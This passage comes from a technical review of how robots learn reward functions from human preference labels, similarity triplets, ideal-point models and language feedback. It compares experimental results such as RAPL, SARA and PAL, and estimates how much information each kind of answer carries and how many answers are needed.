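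In a simple two-dimensional world, a robot had to push objects to a goal while avoiding a forbidden zone, or push two objects to the goal together instead of one at a time. RAPL succeeded about 80% of the time on the first task and 60% on the second, roughly as often as a robot trained on the true reward. Direct prediction was competitive on these tasks. The methods' results differed more in a realistic simulation of a Franka robot arm. In one task, the arm had to push two objects together. In the other, it had to push two rectangular blocks together on a cluttered table and ignore cubes and colors.

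| Test | RAPL | Direct reward prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Success, two objects | About 70% | At most about 10% |
| Success, cluttered table | About 65% | At most about 10% |
| Correlation with true reward, two objects | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Correlation with true reward, cluttered table | 0.61 | 0.26 |
| Correlation with true reward, two objects, Kuka arm | 0.47 | 0.31 |

The correlations measure how well the learned reward rose and fell with the true one during a video, averaged over 100 videos.

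Doubling the data for direct prediction to 300 rankings helped only slightly. RAPL needed much less data. Tian and colleagues report that its success rate was about 65% with 100 rankings, 58% with 50 and 45% with 25. Each ranking of three videos gives three pairwise comparisons, so 25 rankings correspond to 75 preference labels.

For the last row, the researchers trained both rewards on videos of the Franka arm and used them on a Kuka arm, which looks different. The robot trained with RAPL succeeded about as often as one trained on the true reward, while the one trained with direct prediction almost never succeeded. Differences in what the encoders responded to may explain the gap. Maps of these responses show that RAPL's encoder focused on the objects and the goal, while the direct predictor's responded strongly to the robot arm, which had changed, and the background, which was irrelevant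 to the task.

The Kuka test is out of distribution only in the robot's appearance, since the objects, the task and the person's wishes were the same as before. The result is good evidence that preference data can produce a reward that doesn't rely on one kind of spurious feature, but it doesn't show that the reward would suit another person or task.

### The question asked and the training objective

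These results seem to favor preference labels, but both methods used preference answers, so the experiment can't show that preference is the better question. The two methods differed in their training objective, meaning the quantity that training tries to get right. The question and the objective are separate choices:

| | Objective: predict scores | Objective: arrange distances |
|---|---|---|
| **Ask which is better** | Ordinary reward model | RAPL |
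| **Ask which are alike** | Impossible without some preference labels | SIRL |

The RAPL experiment compared the two methods in the top row. The SIRL simulations compared similarity answers used to arrange distances with preference labels used to predict scores. Because both the type of data and the training objective differed, some of SIRL's advantage may have come from its objective.

Comparing the questions fairly would require a version of RAPL that learns from ordinary similarity judgments. It would be easy to build, because the distance formula works as well when the annotator only says which two videos are most alike. It wouldn't need preference labels, since the robot can learn which behavior to aim for from the ideal videos. None of the RAPL experiments included this version, and the other methods tested against RAPL used encoders trained without any human comparisons.

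A simulated annotator also answered every question, ranking videos perfectly by their true reward. The researchers chose videos whose true rewards were spread roughly evenly, but an owner watching a real robot might see mostly bad attempts that are hard to tell apart.

Another problem is that RAPL matched the robot's behavior to the closest of 10 expert demonstrations, while direct prediction had only the rankings. The demonstrations weren't enough by themselves. Several other encoders used the same matching reward, including one trained on 500 demonstrations, and none succeeded much more than 10% of the time. So the rankings did improve RAPL's encoder. But no experiment combined the direct predictor's encoder with the matching reward, so it isn't clear how much of RAPL's lead came from better features and how much from having an example to copy.

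Demonstrations contain a lot of information about preferences. If 10 videos show ideal behavior, each should be preferred to almost any of 100 ordinary videos, which gives about 1,000 preference labels with no extra effort. Luu and colleagues built a method on this idea that needs no human labels. It measures how far each stretch of a robot's behavior advances through the steps of a demonstration, in order, and labels the stretch that makes more progress as preferred. It discards near ties, and it compares each stretch with several demonstrations so that a valid alternative strategy isn't penalized. Robots fine-tuned on these labels did better than robots trained only by imitation. A fairer test of RAPL would have given its competitor some labels of this kind, or at least counted the time spent recording the demonstrations.

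An ordinary reward model can also do well with very few human labels, as Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed in *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They start with about 10 labeled pairs of clips and thousands of unlabeled ones. A pretrained video model measures how similar the clips are, and optimal transport matches unlabeled clips to labeled ones. If one new clip resembles those that people preferred and another resembles those they rejected, the method labels the first as better. It then trains a standard Bradley-Terry reward model on both the human and the inferred labels.

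In simulated locomotion, this raised the average score from 65 with the 10 labels alone to 93, compared with 94 for the true reward. In simulated manipulation, it raised the average success rate from 31% to 68%, compared with 71% for the true reward. A program generated most of these labels. A reward model given program-generated labels for the whole collection scored 92 in locomotion and 80% in manipulation, so its objective was adequate when labels were plentiful.

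These robots learned from fixed recordings, which limits how far they can depart from the recorded behavior. The robots that failed in the experiments by Tien and colleagues could freely try new behavior.

The researchers also tried the method on a real robot arm with labels from a person. With five labels, the arm lifted a banana in 8 of 10 attempts, compared with 5 of 10 for ordinary reward learning. With 10 labels, it opened a drawer in 7 of 10 attempts, again compared with 5 of 10. Ten attempts per task are too few to measure the gain precisely. The method does use similarity, but a machine computes it, so people didn't have to answer triplet questions.

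### Real rankings on a real robot

The December 2024 paper by Tian and colleagues still used a simulated annotator in simulation, but added experiments with human rankings and a real Franka arm. The arm had to pick up a cup by its handle, hold a bag of chips by the edge without crushing them, and pick up a fork by its handle and place it gently in a bowl. It had learned each task by imitating 100 demonstrations, which included good and bad ways of doing it.

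For each task, the end user ranked 20 sets of videos. RAPL learned a reward from them and used it to produce 200 synthetic rankings. The researchers then fine-tuned the robot on these with direct preference optimization, which makes preferred movements more likely and rejected ones less likely, without a simulator. For comparison, they trained ordinary reward models on either the same 20 human rankings or 60, and used those models to produce the synthetic rankings instead. They also fine-tuned a robot directly on 100 human rankings. The end user judged each robot's behavior as good or bad in 15 arrangements of the objects.

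| Share judged good | Cup | Fork | Chips | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 20% | 20% | 40% | 27% |
| RAPL, 20 human rankings | 80% | 50% | 70% | 67% |
| Ordinary reward model, 20 human rankings | 30% | 10% | 40% | 27% |
| Ordinary reward model, 60 human rankings | 70% | 40% | 40% | 50% |
| 100 human rankings used directly | 70% | 70% | 60% | 67% |

On average, RAPL matched the robot that learned from five times as many human rankings. Each attempt is worth about seven percentage points, so the small differences between those two robots on the cup and the chips could easily be chance. RAPL's lead over the ordinary reward model trained on the same 20 rankings is much less likely to be chance. With 20 rankings, the ordinary model gave no average improvement over the untuned robot, though it did improve with 60.

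Human rankings may not have added much for the chips. An encoder trained only to track progress through a task, combined with the same matching reward, reached 60%. On the cup it reached 40%, half of RAPL's score.

This is the best evidence that a robot can learn a person's wishes from images with few preference answers, but the study describes only one end user, whose wishes were easy to state. Like the simulations, the study compares training objectives and amounts of preference data. It does not compare those 20 rankings with similarity triplets collected in the same amount of time.

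### Learning from unreliable labels

Annotators make mistakes, and the Bradley-Terry objective can magnify them. In the first example, the owner's score for path A is 2 higher than for path C, which gives a 0.88 chance that the owner prefers A. Once the reward model has learned this difference, a correct label increases it with a strength of 0.12 while a mistaken label decreases it with a strength of 0.88, so one mistake cancels about seven correct labels.

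Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025), in *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, designed a method called SARA to avoid this. It sorts the paths from the labeled pairs into a preferred pile and a rejected pile. It then splits each pile at random into two halves, and a network summarizes each half as a list of numbers. Training pulls summaries from the same pile together and pushes summaries from different piles apart. SARA reshuffles the halves throughout training, so the network learns what most of the preferred paths have in common, and a few mislabeled ones make little difference. After training, it computes one summary of the whole preferred pile. The reward is how similar the robot's behavior so far is to that summary.

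SARA and RAPL both use preference labels and train on similarity, but only RAPL needs separate expert demonstrations. SARA uses the preferred paths as the example to copy.

Rajaram and colleagues tested SARA on six simulated tasks with one-legged and two-legged walking robots and a kitchen robot. They used between 100 and 500 pairs per task that human experts had labeled by written criteria, and then flipped some of the labels at random. The main competitor was Preference Transformer, a reward model with a Bradley-Terry objective. They also tried adding a filter that drops the labels that fit worst. These are the average scores over the six tasks:

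| Labels flipped | SARA | Preference Transformer | Preference Transformer with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 78 | 77 | 75 |
| 10% | 78 | 77 | 74 |
| 20% | 78 | 67 | 71 |
| 40% | 71 | 61 | 64 |

SARA and the ordinary reward model scored about the same when the labels had few or no errors, but SARA scored higher when a fifth of the labels were wrong. Across all tasks and error rates, its advantage over each competitor was statistically significant (p < 0.01). However, that test counts the four error rates for each task as independent evidence, which overstates the strength of the result. Scores also varied widely between runs.

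Random flips may also exaggerate the benefit. People are most likely to make mistakes on close pairs, such as paths A and B, whose scores differ by only 0.25. By the same arithmetic, a mistaken label on that pair has only about 1.3 times as much effect on the model as a correct one. Random flipping changes as many easy answers as hard ones, and mistakes on easy pairs do the most damage to a Bradley-Terry model.

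Another experiment kept the same labels but changed the objective. This version compared individual paths instead of summaries of many paths, then learned an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward. With 20% of labels flipped, its score fell from 83 to 64 on one hopping data set and from 76 to 57 on one walking data set. On two data sets that included many expert paths, it did about as well as SARA. The researchers accept that ordinary reward models still work well when the labels are good, and recommend SARA mainly for annotators who are rushed or lack expertise.

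SARA's rewards also correlated better with the true rewards in every task and at every error rate, but a higher correlation didn't always lead to better behavior. On one hopping data set with clean labels, SARA's correlation was 0.55 and Preference Transformer's was −0.09, yet Preference Transformer's robot scored 90 and SARA's scored 80. The correlations of 0.59 and 0.38 in the RAPL study are therefore weaker evidence than the success rates.

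### The limits of copying good behavior

RAPL and SARA both reward a robot for resembling behavior that people liked, so no behavior can score higher than a perfect match. This may protect against failures like the one Tien and colleagues found in the feeding task. A robot rewarded for resembling good feeding has less to gain by moving the spoon past the mouth, provided its representation distinguishes the two positions.

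Relying on similarity to preferred examples can limit a robot in the same way. If all the owner's preferred paths were between 10 and 20 cm high, a path at 5 cm might please them more, but it would look less like the examples. A reward model that had learned "lower is better" would choose it. Which approach generalizes better depends on whether people in the new situation want more of the quality they liked or something close to the earlier examples.

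Rajaram and colleagues report two small tests of generalization. In one, they trained SARA on preferences about a one-legged hopping robot and used the learned reward to train a two-legged walker, after copying the single leg's measurements to stand for both legs. The walker did only slightly worse than one trained on preferences about walking. In the other, the preferred examples showed a simulated arm always moving counterclockwise to a large target. The arm then moved counterclockwise to a small target in a new place, even though clockwise was shorter. The researchers assembled those examples themselves to represent a person's preference.

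Neither RAPL nor SARA has been tested on a second user, such as the owner's sister. Their supporters could reply that she doesn't need a shared representation if 20 rankings per task are enough to learn her preferences from scratch. For one person with three tasks, that is 60 rankings, or about a third of a day at the rate that Tian and colleagues report. For a family of four with ten tasks each, it is 800 rankings, or about four days of work, and a shared representation begins to look worthwhile.

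That representation might also come from preference labels. Rajaram and colleagues suggest sorting the paths into more categories, such as "preferred and fast", "preferred and slow" and "rejected", so that one network could learn what several people want. They haven't tested this, because it would require new labels from people who want different things.

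## The case for combining the two or asking a richer question

If preference labels from several people could reveal the features they share, a project could build a shared representation without asking anyone a similarity question. The psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed a model for this in 1950, called the ideal-point model. In this model, each person has an ideal item in mind, which need not exist, and prefers whichever of two items is closer to it. People disagree because they have different ideals, but they all measure closeness in the same way.

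### Learning a shared distance from preferences

Write x and y for the representations of two items and u for a person's ideal. The person prefers x to y when

(x − u)ᵀ M (x − u) < (y − u)ᵀ M (y − u)

M is a table of weights that everyone shares. Its diagonal entries set how much each feature counts, and the other entries let features interact. *Simultaneous Preference and Metric Learning from Paired Comparisons* (Xu and Davenport, 2020) introduced a method for learning M and one person's ideal together. It gives the example of a shoe buyer whose preferred material changes with the price, a dependence that a plain distance can't represent.

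Without interactions, the squared distance of a mug's path from someone's ideal is

a × (height − ideal height)² + b × (laptop distance − ideal laptop distance)²

Suppose the owner and the sister each have a favorite height and a favorite laptop distance. The robot doesn't know these favorites or the weights a and b. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose each person can say exactly how much farther one path is from their ideal than another, in squared units of ten centimeters. In each question, the two paths differ in only one feature.

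| First path vs. second path | Owner: how much farther the second is | Sister: how much farther the second is |
|---|---|---|
| Height 10 cm vs. 30 cm | 0 | Not asked |
| Height 10 cm vs. 50 cm | 8 | −8 |
| Laptop distance 60 cm vs. 40 cm | Not asked | 0 |
| Laptop distance 60 cm vs. 20 cm | 32 | 16 |

The owner is indifferent between 10 and 30 cm, so their ideal height is 20 cm. A height of 50 cm is three units from the ideal and 10 cm is one unit from it, so 8 = a × (9 − 1) and a is 1. By the same reasoning, the sister's ideal laptop distance is 50 cm and b is 2.

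By itself, the owner's laptop answer fits a weight of 1 with an ideal of 80 cm, a weight of 2 with 60 cm, or a weight of 4 with 50 cm. The sister's answers show that the weight is 2, so the owner's ideal is 60 cm. Similarly, the owner's height weight shows that the sister's ideal height is 40 cm. Each has four unknowns and gave three answers, but together they have six unknowns and six answers.

The robot can now predict a similarity triplet nobody has answered. Under this measure, the high path D is 16 from path A and the near path E is 32 from A, so people should pair A with D. That prediction holds only if people judge similarity by the same measure they use for preferences.

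### How many labels each person must give

*One for All* (Canal, Mason and colleagues, 2022) gives the general count of answers needed to learn M and each person's ideal. If the representation has d numbers, M has D = d(d + 1)/2 separate weights and each ideal has d coordinates, so K people must give at least D + dK exact answers in total, or d + D/K each.

| Numbers in the representation | One person alone | Each of 10 people | Each of 500 people |
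|---|---|---|---|
| 6, as in SIRL | 27 | About 8 | About 6 |
| 32, as in RAPL | 560 | About 85 | About 33 |

Ordinary preference labels record only which item wins, so people have to give more of them. But Canal and colleagues show that the number needed per person grows roughly as d + d²/K, where d is the number of dimensions describing the items and K is the number of people. In a large group, learning the shared measure therefore takes almost no extra labels from each person.

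Triplets would not lower the minimum number of answers. *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons* (Wang, So and Vinayak, 2024) points out that a preference label resembles a triplet with a hidden anchor, because the person compares two items with an ideal that nobody else can see. Learning M from triplets with a visible anchor would take D exact answers, and each person would still need to give d labels to locate their ideal, so the total is again D + dK. If the ideal-point model is right, the choice between the two questions depends on which one people answer faster and more reliably. A project could also mix them, since both kinds of answer fit into the same equations, but none of these three papers tested a mixture.

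Triplets have an advantage when each person will answer only a few questions. Wang and colleagues prove that d or fewer preference labels per person generally reveal nothing about M, even with infinitely many people. In the mug example, if everyone answered one height question and one laptop question, any values of a and b would fit, because each person's ideal could shift to compensate. Triplets avoid this problem because the answers don't depend on a hidden ideal. However, the robot would still have too few preference labels to locate anyone's ideal.

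Items that fall into groups whose members vary in only a few ways are an exception. The owner's two height questions were enough to find *a* because the laptop distance stayed fixed. Wang and colleagues learn the measure within each group and then combine the results. In simulations with ten features and 80 groups, where the items in each group varied along a single line, two labels per person were enough for good results. Recovery can fail as items move away from their groups, and someone has to find or build such groups first.

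The people in the pool also have to want different things. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) studies a related model in which each person's reward is a weighted sum of shared features. Pooling is fully efficient only if people's weights together cover every direction that could change the best choice. A simple learner's total loss from bad choices then stays bounded, but otherwise the loss keeps growing for every learner in a broad class. The robot would therefore learn nothing about laptop distance from a thousand owners whose laptops are all spill-proof.

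### Ideal points and real preferences

Xu and Davenport tried their method on applicants to a PhD program at Georgia Tech. For 88 applicants whom the program had ranked, the method identified over 90% of the top 22 from less than a fifth of the possible comparisons. All the comparisons came from the same group of applicants, so this result measures efficiency, not generalization to new applicants.

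A second data set recorded only whether applicants were denied, admitted or given a fellowship. The ideal applicant learned from it scored about 162 out of 170 on the quantitative part of the entrance exam, although Xu and Davenport expected the maximum. They explain that the program considered factors that were not in the data, and that some denied applicants had higher scores than some fellowship winners. M can reweight and combine the features it is given but can't supply missing ones, so the model may learn a spurious pattern instead.

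Canal and colleagues used a data set in which 48 people had compared every pair of 37 colors. They represented each color by its three coordinates in CIELAB, a color space designed so that equal distances look like equal differences. They then compared three ways of predicting held-out answers:

- One set of weights shared by everyone did slightly better than separate weights when each person gave fewer than 20 labels.
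- Separate weights for each person did better when there were many labels. Canal and colleagues expected this, because three features are few enough to learn from one person.
- Fixing the weights so that distance matched perceived difference did markedly worse than learning them.

In the last result, the best predictions relied mostly on lightness, even though people see differences in hue just as well. A perfect map of how people see color would have given the robot useful coordinates but the wrong weights, which preference labels had to correct. That favors using both kinds of data, but the test used the same people and colors as the training data, so it doesn't show which measure would carry over to new ones.

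*PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) extended the model to text and images. It treats each person's ideal as a blend of a few shared prototypes, so a new user's labels only have to determine the blend. In simulations, a few labels were enough to predict a new user's preferences about as accurately as those of existing users. This is the same test as in the example of the owner's sister, but with simulated people. Another experiment added color filters to images to create two groups with different tastes. *PAL* predicted 95.2% of choices correctly, compared with 75.4% for a model with a single set of preferences.

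The advantage almost vanished on real ratings of text summaries, where accuracy was 59.3% with one prototype, 59.7% with five and 59.5% with ten. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the data, because the annotators followed a strict rubric and the project kept only those who agreed with its researchers. That is plausible, but it means researchers can't use these ratings to test whether prototypes help when people disagree. Kang notes that the wider evidence is also mixed, with some studies finding that personalized reward models do no better than ordinary ones.

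### Asking which pair is easier to tell apart

A preference label shows which behavior an annotator prefers but not how strongly. *Comparing Comparisons* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a distinguishability query, which shows the annotator two pairs of behaviors. The annotator says which pair is easier to distinguish, then states a preference between the two behaviors in that pair only.

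In the first example, the owner's scores for A and B differ by 0.25, and those for A and C differ by 2. The owner should find A and C easier to distinguish than A and B, and then pick A over C. The robot learns that the owner prefers A to C and that the gap between them is larger than the gap between A and B. Two ordinary labels would give it only the winner of each pair. The owner also doesn't have to choose between A and B, where a mistake is most likely.

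Feng and colleagues relate these answers to cardinal utility, in which both the sign and the size of a difference are meaningful. They also developed a way to select informative queries that are easy to answer. They report faster learning from less data on standard benchmarks, especially in classical control tasks, where the strength of a preference matters most. These efficiency gains don't establish whether the learned rewards hold up outside the training range.

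Owners could take "distinguish" to mean telling the paths apart by appearance. Paths D and E look very different, with a squared distance of 32, but the owner scores them equally, while the owner slightly prefers A to B even though those paths look almost the same. An owner who goes by appearance will say D and E are easier to distinguish, and the robot will wrongly infer a strong preference between them. The question works only if people judge how clearly one option is better, so its wording has to make that plain.

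### Asking what makes an example better

Annotators often know why they prefer something. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, ask which of two examples a person prefers, which example has the better value of individual features, and which features mattered to the choice. The training penalty combines two parts:

loss = (1 − β) × loss on whole examples + β × loss on single features

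Both parts use the Bradley-Terry formula, and a β of 0.5 worked best. The method assumes that the total reward is a weighted sum of the rewards for each feature.

The method also infers something from what people leave out. Suppose the owner prefers A to C and mentions height and the laptop but not trip time. The method then creates a new training pair with the trip times swapped, so that A takes 7 seconds and C takes 5, and assumes the owner would still prefer A. The original label also fitted an owner who simply wanted the quicker path, and the new pair rules that out. With five unmentioned features, swapping them in every combination produces up to 31 extra pairs from one answer.

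Peng and colleagues tested this with imaginary mushrooms that had six features, such as color and smell, and with rewards that depended on one, three or all six. The full method learned accurate rewards from fewer examples than plain preference labels did, and the difference was largest when the reward depended on few features. The full method also did better than plain labels on a flight-booking task with 20 reward functions. For that task, real people described the preferences they had been assigned, and GPT-4 identified the features they mentioned.

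They then recruited 36 people for the mushroom task and assigned 12 to each of three kinds of question. The results again favored the full method. But the researchers had given participants the reward functions and taught them to calculate each mushroom's score, so the participants weren't expressing their own preferences.

The comparison also counts pairs of mushrooms rather than answers. Someone who compares two mushrooms and then all six of their features answers seven questions, while someone in the plain-label group answers one. The study shows that a richer answer teaches more per example, but not that it teaches more than the same number of separate answers would.

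Swapping irrelevant features ought to help with spurious features in particular, but the experiments didn't test this directly. The mushroom pairs were drawn at random, so no irrelevant feature consistently went with the better mushroom. A stronger test would be to train on pairs where the tastier mushroom is always heavier, for example, and test on pairs where it is lighter.

### Asking how to improve a behavior

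In *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*, Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025) show the person only one path and ask how to improve it. The person might reply, "Move farther from the stove." Before the robot can use that reply, it has to map the words to its own movements.

It learns this from pairs of paths labeled with a sentence about how they differ, such as "move faster" if the second path is quicker. The sentence doesn't imply that faster is better, so this stage resembles the first stage of the similarity-first plan. One network turns each path into a vector, and another does the same for each sentence. Training adjusts both networks so that the sentence's vector points in the same direction as the change from the first path's vector to the second's.

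The robot can then add a user's sentence to a path to get an imaginary, improved path. If the representation holds height and laptop distance, path C is (5, 2), and "farther from the laptop" might turn it into (5, 3). The reward model learns two things from this reply, both through the Bradley-Terry formula:

- The user prefers (5, 3) to the original (5, 2).
- The user prefers (5, 3) to the result of other sentences they could have said, such as (4, 2) for "lower".

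The second inference can be wrong for a single reply. The owner in the first example values those two improvements equally but has to mention one first. Still, using both inferences worked better in simulation than using either alone.

Hirota and colleagues compared the method with ordinary preference labels on a real robot arm that had to pick up a spoon while avoiding a pan. Ten people used both methods, giving 20 answers with each. After every five answers, they rated the path the robot ranked highest. The ratings were higher overall with language (p < 0.05), and average scores in a survey afterwards were 23.9% higher. These participants had their own opinions of the robot's behavior, unlike those in the mushroom study.

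The researchers also tried choosing the most informative path to show next. Survey scores rose by another 8.3%, but the ratings of the robot's behavior didn't improve significantly.

This was again mainly a test of efficiency. The robot chose from 32 paths that weren't in its pretraining data, but the kitchen, objects and task were the same. The pretraining used 321 recorded paths and 496 sentences, most of them variations written by a language model. A fair annotation budget would include the work of preparing that data, since the plain-label method doesn't need sentences.

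### Time and features that nobody can name

Richer questions don't necessarily take longer to answer, so using them need not mean asking fewer. In the language study, participants took 11.3% less time per answer than with preference labels, even though they had to type, because they watched one path instead of two and didn't have to choose between nearly equal options. Nine of the ten called the language method time-efficient, and only one said so of the comparisons. But the language method wasn't clearly easier, since six participants found it convenient and eight found comparisons convenient.

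The mushroom study is less conclusive. People who compared features without describing what mattered took longer (p = 0.03) and were more frustrated than those who gave plain labels. People who also described the important features didn't take significantly longer (p = 0.41), but with groups of 12, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. Peng and colleagues suggest that describing what matters is more natural than commenting on every feature. The distinguishability query may save effort on close calls, but the annotator has to look at two pairs before giving one preference.

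A more serious objection is that feature questions and spoken corrections rely on people being able to name what they care about. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that someone may prefer a football to a basketball without caring about its size, color or bounce. They add that a robot may struggle to connect a vague description to the right feature, and that irrelevant features are hard to swap in text. Their partial solution is to let people use their own words and have a language model match those words to a list of features, which someone still has to write.

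Hirota and colleagues reply that their networks don't need a list of features. They used one (speed, distance from the pan and success with the spoon) only to generate the training sentences. They suggest adding descriptions from people and using image models to name the objects in a scene. For now, the robot can process only feedback about objects it saw in pretraining, and mostly about one feature at a time, so feedback like "Be careful around that stove" is still too ambiguous.

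Distinguishability queries and ideal-point models don't require anyone to name a feature, but ideal-point models need a representation that already contains the relevant features.

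## How much each answer tells and what it costs

The choice between triplets and preference labels depends partly on how much a robot learns from each answer and how long a person takes to give it. None of the studies described here timed both kinds of question on the same items with the same people. The evidence comes from information theory and from separate measurements of each kind of answer.

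### Information about the open question

Information is measured in bits, and one bit settles a question with two equally likely answers. A preference label therefore carries at most 1 bit, as *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) notes. An odd-one-out judgment on a triplet has three possible answers, so it carries at most log2(3), or about 1.58 bits. Going by those limits alone, a triplet judgment would give up to 58% more information than a label.

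An answer reaches its limit only if the robot can't predict it and the person never makes mistakes. It also has to bear on something the robot needs to know. Suppose the robot is serving either the mug's owner or the neighbor with the opposite preferences, and considers them equally likely. The value of a question is the robot's uncertainty about the answer, minus the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew who was answering. For the three paths in the first example, this gives:

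| Question | Owner's answer | Neighbor's answer | Information about who it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you prefer A or C? | A, with probability 0.88 | A, with probability 0.12 | 0.47 bits |
| Do you prefer A or B? | A, with probability 0.56 | A, with probability 0.44 | 0.01 bits |
| Which two of A, B and C are most alike? | A and B | A and B | 0 bits |

The label on A and C is about 40 times as informative as the label on A and B, even though the robot is equally unsure of both answers beforehand. With A and B, nearly all the uncertainty comes from people who hardly care which path they get. *Beyond Labels* (Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the same calculation to choose questions about whether words are positive or negative. This leads to fewer questions about neutral words such as "table", because people's labels for them vary but reveal little.

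The triplet gives the robot no information in this case, but an error-free triplet would give a full bit if the robot thought people were equally likely to describe paths by position or by trip time. A bit about the mug's color would not help the robot learn the preferences of an owner who doesn't care about color.

### How many triplets it takes to place an item

Suppose the robot has a map of n paths in d dimensions and has to add a new one. The answer to "Is the new path more like A or more like C?" shows which side of the line midway between A and C the new path is on. The lines for all pairs of old paths divide the map into regions. Within each region, the order of the old paths from nearest to farthest is the same.

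In *Low-Dimensional Embedding using Adaptively Selected Ordinal Data*, Jamieson and Nowak use the fact that the number of regions grows roughly as n^(2d). Each answer supplies at most one bit, so finding the right region takes on the order of d log n answers. With 1,000 paths, d × log2(n) is about 20 for two features and 60 for six. Doubling the number of paths adds only d to that figure. These figures leave out a constant multiplier, so they show how the number of answers needed grows but not the exact number.

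Building the whole map from scratch takes at least on the order of dn log n answers, where n is the number of paths and d is the number of features. For 1,000 paths and two features, that is about 20,000 of the nearly 500 million possible questions. To get near this minimum, a project has to choose each question based on the earlier answers. Jamieson and Nowak prove that a project that chose its questions at random would have to ask almost all of the possible questions to settle every comparison.

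Most projects can tolerate a few wrong comparisons. *Estimation of perceptual scales using ordinal embedding* (2019) advises psychologists to start with dn log n or twice that many triplets, which should recover the map up to a small error. Results from the largest collection of triplets fit this rule well. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023) reports 4.70 million odd-one-out answers about photographs of 1,854 objects. The rule suggests about 1.3 million triplets for its 66-dimensional model. An earlier model trained on the first 1.46 million answers was already 64.6% accurate, and the model trained on the larger data set was 64.1% accurate. The extra answers revealed finer distinctions, raising the number of dimensions from 49 to 66.

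A designer rarely knows the number of dimensions, d, in advance. *LORE* (2026) estimates it from the triplets while building the map, which helps avoid collecting extra triplets for dimensions that people don't use.

By this rule, mapping the 10,000 paths in the JacoRobot simulation by their four features would take about 530,000 triplets, but 1,000 were enough for SIRL. The rule applies when the answers are the only information about the items. SIRL needed fewer because its network computes a path's place on the map from measurements such as position and angle, so correcting three paths also moves thousands of others.

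A similar bound applies to preference labels once the map exists. In the ideal-point model, a person's ideal is another point on the map, and distance from it gives their ranking of the paths. Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking Using Pairwise Comparisons*, found that slightly more than d log n well-chosen comparisons identify such a ranking on average, where n is the number of paths and d the number of features. For 1,000 paths and two features, the owner's sister would need to give about 20 labels if she never made a mistake, roughly as many answers as it takes to place one new path.

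### How disagreement raises the requirement

These figures assume that the robot interprets every answer correctly. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, extend the bound to a teacher and a student who sometimes disagree. If a fraction ε of the teacher's answers is the opposite of what the student's map implies, the requirement becomes at least on the order of

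d log n / (1 − H(ε)), where H(ε) = −ε log2(ε) − (1 − ε) log2(1 − ε)

The disagreement removes H(ε) bits from each answer. When ε is 0.1, H(ε) is 0.1 × 3.32 + 0.9 × 0.15, or 0.47. Each answer then conveys 0.53 bits, so the student needs 1/0.53, or 1.9, times as many answers as it would without disagreement.

| Answers flipped | Useful bits per answer | Answers needed, compared with no flips |
|---|---|---|
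| 0% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| 20% | 0.28 | 3.6 |
| 30% | 0.12 | 8.4 |
| 40% | 0.03 | 34 |

If 20 answers would be enough without errors, 38 are needed when 10% are flipped and 168 when 30% are. Tripling the error rate in this case more than quadruples the number of answers needed.

The same arithmetic works for human mistakes and for preference labels, as long as the mistakes flip answers at random. If the mistakes follow a pattern, its estimates are too optimistic. For example, if most people judged robot paths from the same misleading camera angle, collecting more answers would only reinforce the error.

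### How often people agree

The noise ceiling is the highest accuracy any model can reach when predicting human answers, given how often people disagree. To estimate it for THINGS, Hebart and colleagues gave sets of 1,000 triplets to many people and calculated how many chose the most common answer. They note that this slightly overstates the ceiling, because it always counts whichever answer happened to be most popular in the sample.

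Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) collected triplets at several levels of difficulty for *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* and measured agreement by comparing each person's answer with the majority of four others. *Revealing Key Dimensions Underlying the Recognition of Dynamic Human Actions* measured agreement on videos of people's actions, which are closer to robot paths than photographs are.

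*TaP* (2025) measured how often annotators agreed on preference labels for 300 pairs of chatbot responses. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked 10 people to redo some of their choices between chatbot responses after three days.

| Question | Material | Measure | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triplet | Photographs of objects | Share choosing the most common answer | 68–69% |
| Triplet | Photographs of objects | Same person, 16 to 20 triplets later | 86% |
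| Triplet | Photographs from three categories | Match with the majority of others | 62% |
| Triplet | Photographs from one category | Match with the majority of others | 66% |
| Triplet | Two photographs from one category, one from another | Match with the majority of others | 89% |
| Triplet | Action videos, online | Consistency between people | 57% |
| Triplet | Action videos, in the laboratory | Consistency between people | 70% |
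| Preference label | Chatbot responses | Agreement between people | Almost 80% |
| Preference label | Chatbot responses | Same person, three days later | 68% |

The table doesn't show that people are more reliable when they give preferences. Guessing gives 33% on a triplet but 50% on a preference label without ties. The measures also differ. If each annotator independently has an 11% chance of giving the wrong label, two of them agree only 80% of the time. Similarly, someone who makes a mistake 20% of the time in each session will repeat 68% of their choices.

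The comparison is fairer in bits. Muttenthaler and colleagues use 66.67% as the noise ceiling for THINGS. If a third of the answers are wrong and the errors are split evenly between the other two options, a triplet conveys 0.33 bits instead of 1.58. A preference label conveys 0.49 bits with an 11% error rate and 0.28 with a 20% error rate. On these rough figures, disagreement eliminates the triplet's theoretical advantage.

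Averages can make either kind of answer look less informative than it is. If people were unanimous on half the triplets and chose at random on the rest, the ceiling would still be 66.67%, but the average triplet would convey 0.79 bits. Agreement does vary between triplets of photographs, and it is 89% when two of the images share a category. But a model may not learn much from easy questions, because it can often predict the answers. Most ordinary vision models already agreed with people on more than 80% of those triplets.

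Disagreement can also reflect real differences between people. When the same person saw a THINGS triplet again, they gave the same answer 86% of the time, though some people may have remembered their earlier answer. If people's maps differ, a shared map will be slightly wrong for everybody, and a more accurate personal map would need triplets from each person.

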